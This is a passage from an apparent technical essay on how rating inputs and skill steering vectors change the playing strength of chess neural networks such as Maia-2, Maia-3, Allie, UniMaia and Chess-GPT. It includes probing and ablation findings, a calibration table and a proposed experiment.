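Maia-2's output layer has about 1.9 million weights, enough to learn a good deal about how to respond to a particular threat. Chess-GPT's output layer scores only 32 characters, so it has just 512 × 32 = 16,384 weights. Retraining that smaller layer on games with random openings would be a stricter test of whether the model already has the information it needs. The experiment would also test a model that has to work out the position from text, whereas Maia-2 receives the board directly.

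All 172 concepts describe the current board, and Jiao and colleagues leave planning and long-term judgement to future work. Low ratings could preserve knowledge of the current board, such as knowing that a knight has too few defenders, and still prevent the calculation needed to see that a sacrifice leads to checkmate in three moves.

### When the rating changes the calculation

There is some evidence that more complex judgements vary with the rating. Tang and colleagues trained probes to predict Stockfish's overall evaluation of middlegame positions from Maia-2's activations. Probes on the activations after the transformer blocks did better at higher ratings. The rating made little difference for simpler facts, such as whether the player has two bishops or can capture the queen.

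This doesn't contradict *Playing Dumb*, which measured only the simpler kind of fact. Tang and colleagues also found that the evaluation was easier to read before the ratings entered the network than afterwards. They suggest that the later blocks may be adjusting for human imperfection. If so, Maia-2 would first compute a fairly good evaluation and then make it less accurate to match the player, more so at low ratings. That would support the idea of withheld ability, although less of the evaluation would remain in the final activations.

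Higher ratings shift the computation in Maia-3 into deeper layers. Litman also compared the effects of the model's individual attention heads on knight forks. One head in an early layer contributed about the same amount at every rating. Two heads in later layers, at least one of which seems to follow the pattern of a knight's moves, contributed four to eight times as much at 2500 as at 700. At 2500, these two heads accounted for 30% of the total effect of all the heads.

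Litman concludes that a higher rating probably makes the network rely more on specialised circuits it already has, rather than switching on entirely new ones. This falls between adding ability and changing how existing ability is used. The fork detector exists at a rating of 700 but has little influence on the move. The experiment measures how removing a head changes the final score, so it can't show whether the head itself computes more at high ratings or later layers make more use of its output.

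Most of the shift in depth happened at low ratings. For knight forks, the shift was 0.88 layers, of which 0.56 came below a rating of 1200 and only 0.12 between 1500 and 2000. That last range is roughly the gap between Karvonen's weak and strong groups. If Chess-GPT behaves similarly, a vector made from those groups may mostly change how strongly existing calculations affect the move, rather than which layers perform them.

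### Ratings as a trained input

Skill conditioning, which gives a model the ratings as input, is mathematically close to steering. In Maia-3, Monroe and colleagues represent the rating as a point on the line between a weak vector and a strong vector, and attach that point to the description of every square. Changing the rating therefore adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the input for every square.

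Training adjusts Maia-3's rating vectors together with the rest of the network, so that the model predicts the moves of players at each rating. Karvonen's vector, by contrast, is computed after training from average activations, and its scale doesn't correspond to rating points. It also probably raises the model's estimate of both players' strength, while Maia-2 and Maia-3 have a separate input for each player's strength.

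*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, which is closer to Chess-GPT because it also processes a game as a sequence of moves. Allie is a transformer with 355 million parameters, trained on 91 million Lichess blitz games. Two vectors for the players' ratings come before the first move, and attention makes them available at every later move. Allie therefore has information about skill from both the stated ratings and the moves, whereas Chess-GPT has only the moves.

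Siu and Istead (2026), in *UniMaia*, let the user state the ratings in ordinary English, along with details such as the time control. A language model encodes the prompt, and a trained branch uses it to adjust the activations of a network from the engine Leela Chess Zero. The engine's own weights stay fixed. (PGN-style headers with ratings and time controls went only to the language models that UniMaia was compared with.)

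UniMaia clearly plays below its ability, because setting the branch's output to zero would restore the original engine network, whatever rating the prompt requests. Siu and Istead found that move probabilities changed fairly smoothly with the requested rating, but when that rating was far below those in the training data, play partly drifted back towards that of the stronger engine. Subtracting Chess-GPT's skill vector instead made the models much weaker than the players who defined the weak group. Neither method reliably extends the skill scale beyond the players in the data.

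### How closely strength follows the requested rating

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues measured this in 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people on Lichess. They set Allie's rating to match each opponent's, so a perfectly adjusted model would score 50% at every level. They also tested Allie with search, which lets it examine possible continuations before moving, and the original Maia networks, choosing the one trained on players closest to the opponent's rating. The results correspond to these ratings:

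| System | Against 1100-rated players | Against 2500-rated players | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 1251 | 2138 | 146 |
| Allie | 1134 | 2136 | 127 |
| Allie with fixed search | 1180 | 2318 | 80 |
| Allie with adaptive search | 1196 | 2528 | 49 |

Without search, Allie played close to the requested rating at the lower end but fell 364 points short at 2500. Raising the requested rating by 1,400 points raised its measured strength by about 1,000. Against players above 2400, it scored only 11.1%.

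Randomness in the model's choice of moves explains only part of the shortfall. A version that always played its most probable move, with the rating fixed at 2500, performed at only 2260 against 2500-rated players. It performed at 1799 against 1100-rated players, but it won nearly every game at that level, and the estimate there is the least precise.

The gap closed when Allie was given adaptive search, which examined an average of 50 continuations per move, and more in positions where Allie predicted that a person would think longer. The rating input can make the network imitate stronger players only as far as its calculations allow, while search adds more calculation. This is probably the clearest example of the difference between using ability and adding it. A skill vector, like the rating input, adds no calculation, so it should run into a similar limit.

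UniMaia has no comparable figures, because Siu and Istead tested it on recorded positions and played no games. On a set of blitz positions it predicted 55.5% of human moves, close to Allie's 56.4%. But good prediction doesn't guarantee the right playing strength. Allie predicted moves almost equally well with and without search (55.9% and 55.7%), yet its strength against 2500-rated players differed by nearly 400 points between the two settings.

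### Comparing steering with conditioning

The most direct comparison would use one model that allows both methods. An experimenter could train a network like Chess-GPT on game records, half of which have the players' ratings at the top. The model would then learn to use the ratings when they are present and to infer skill from the moves when they aren't.

Games from random openings would be a natural test of whether the vector adds ability or changes how existing ability is used. The model would play Stockfish from the same openings without ratings, with high ratings for both players, and with the skill vector but no ratings. If high ratings restored most of its strength, the model must have been playing badly largely because the openings led it to imitate weak players. If high ratings helped little and the vector helped much more, the vector would probably be doing something besides raising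 the imitated skill, such as bringing unusual activations closer to normal. The result would need careful interpretation because the training data would contain hardly any strong players who open with random-looking moves, so the model might learn to give the moves more weight than the ratings.

Such a model would also provide a cleaner skill vector, because the moves, opening and material could be held constant. The experimenter could run the same game through the model twice, once with ratings of 2100 in the text and once with 1400, and subtract the activations.

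Let u be this cleaner vector and v a vector made from different games by Karvonen's method. A projection splits v into a part along u and a remainder. If the cosine similarity between u and v were 0.6, the part along u would account for 0.6², or 36%, of v's squared length. The experimenter could add each part separately, scaled to the same length, and rerun the matches. A gain from the part along u would support the skill explanation. A gain from the remainder would be harder to interpret, because the model might represent a stated rating and a skill level inferred from the moves in different directions. The experimenter could then train probes for threats and forks without steering and apply them with each part added. This would help show whether the extra wins came with a more accurate representation of the board or only with better use of the existing one.
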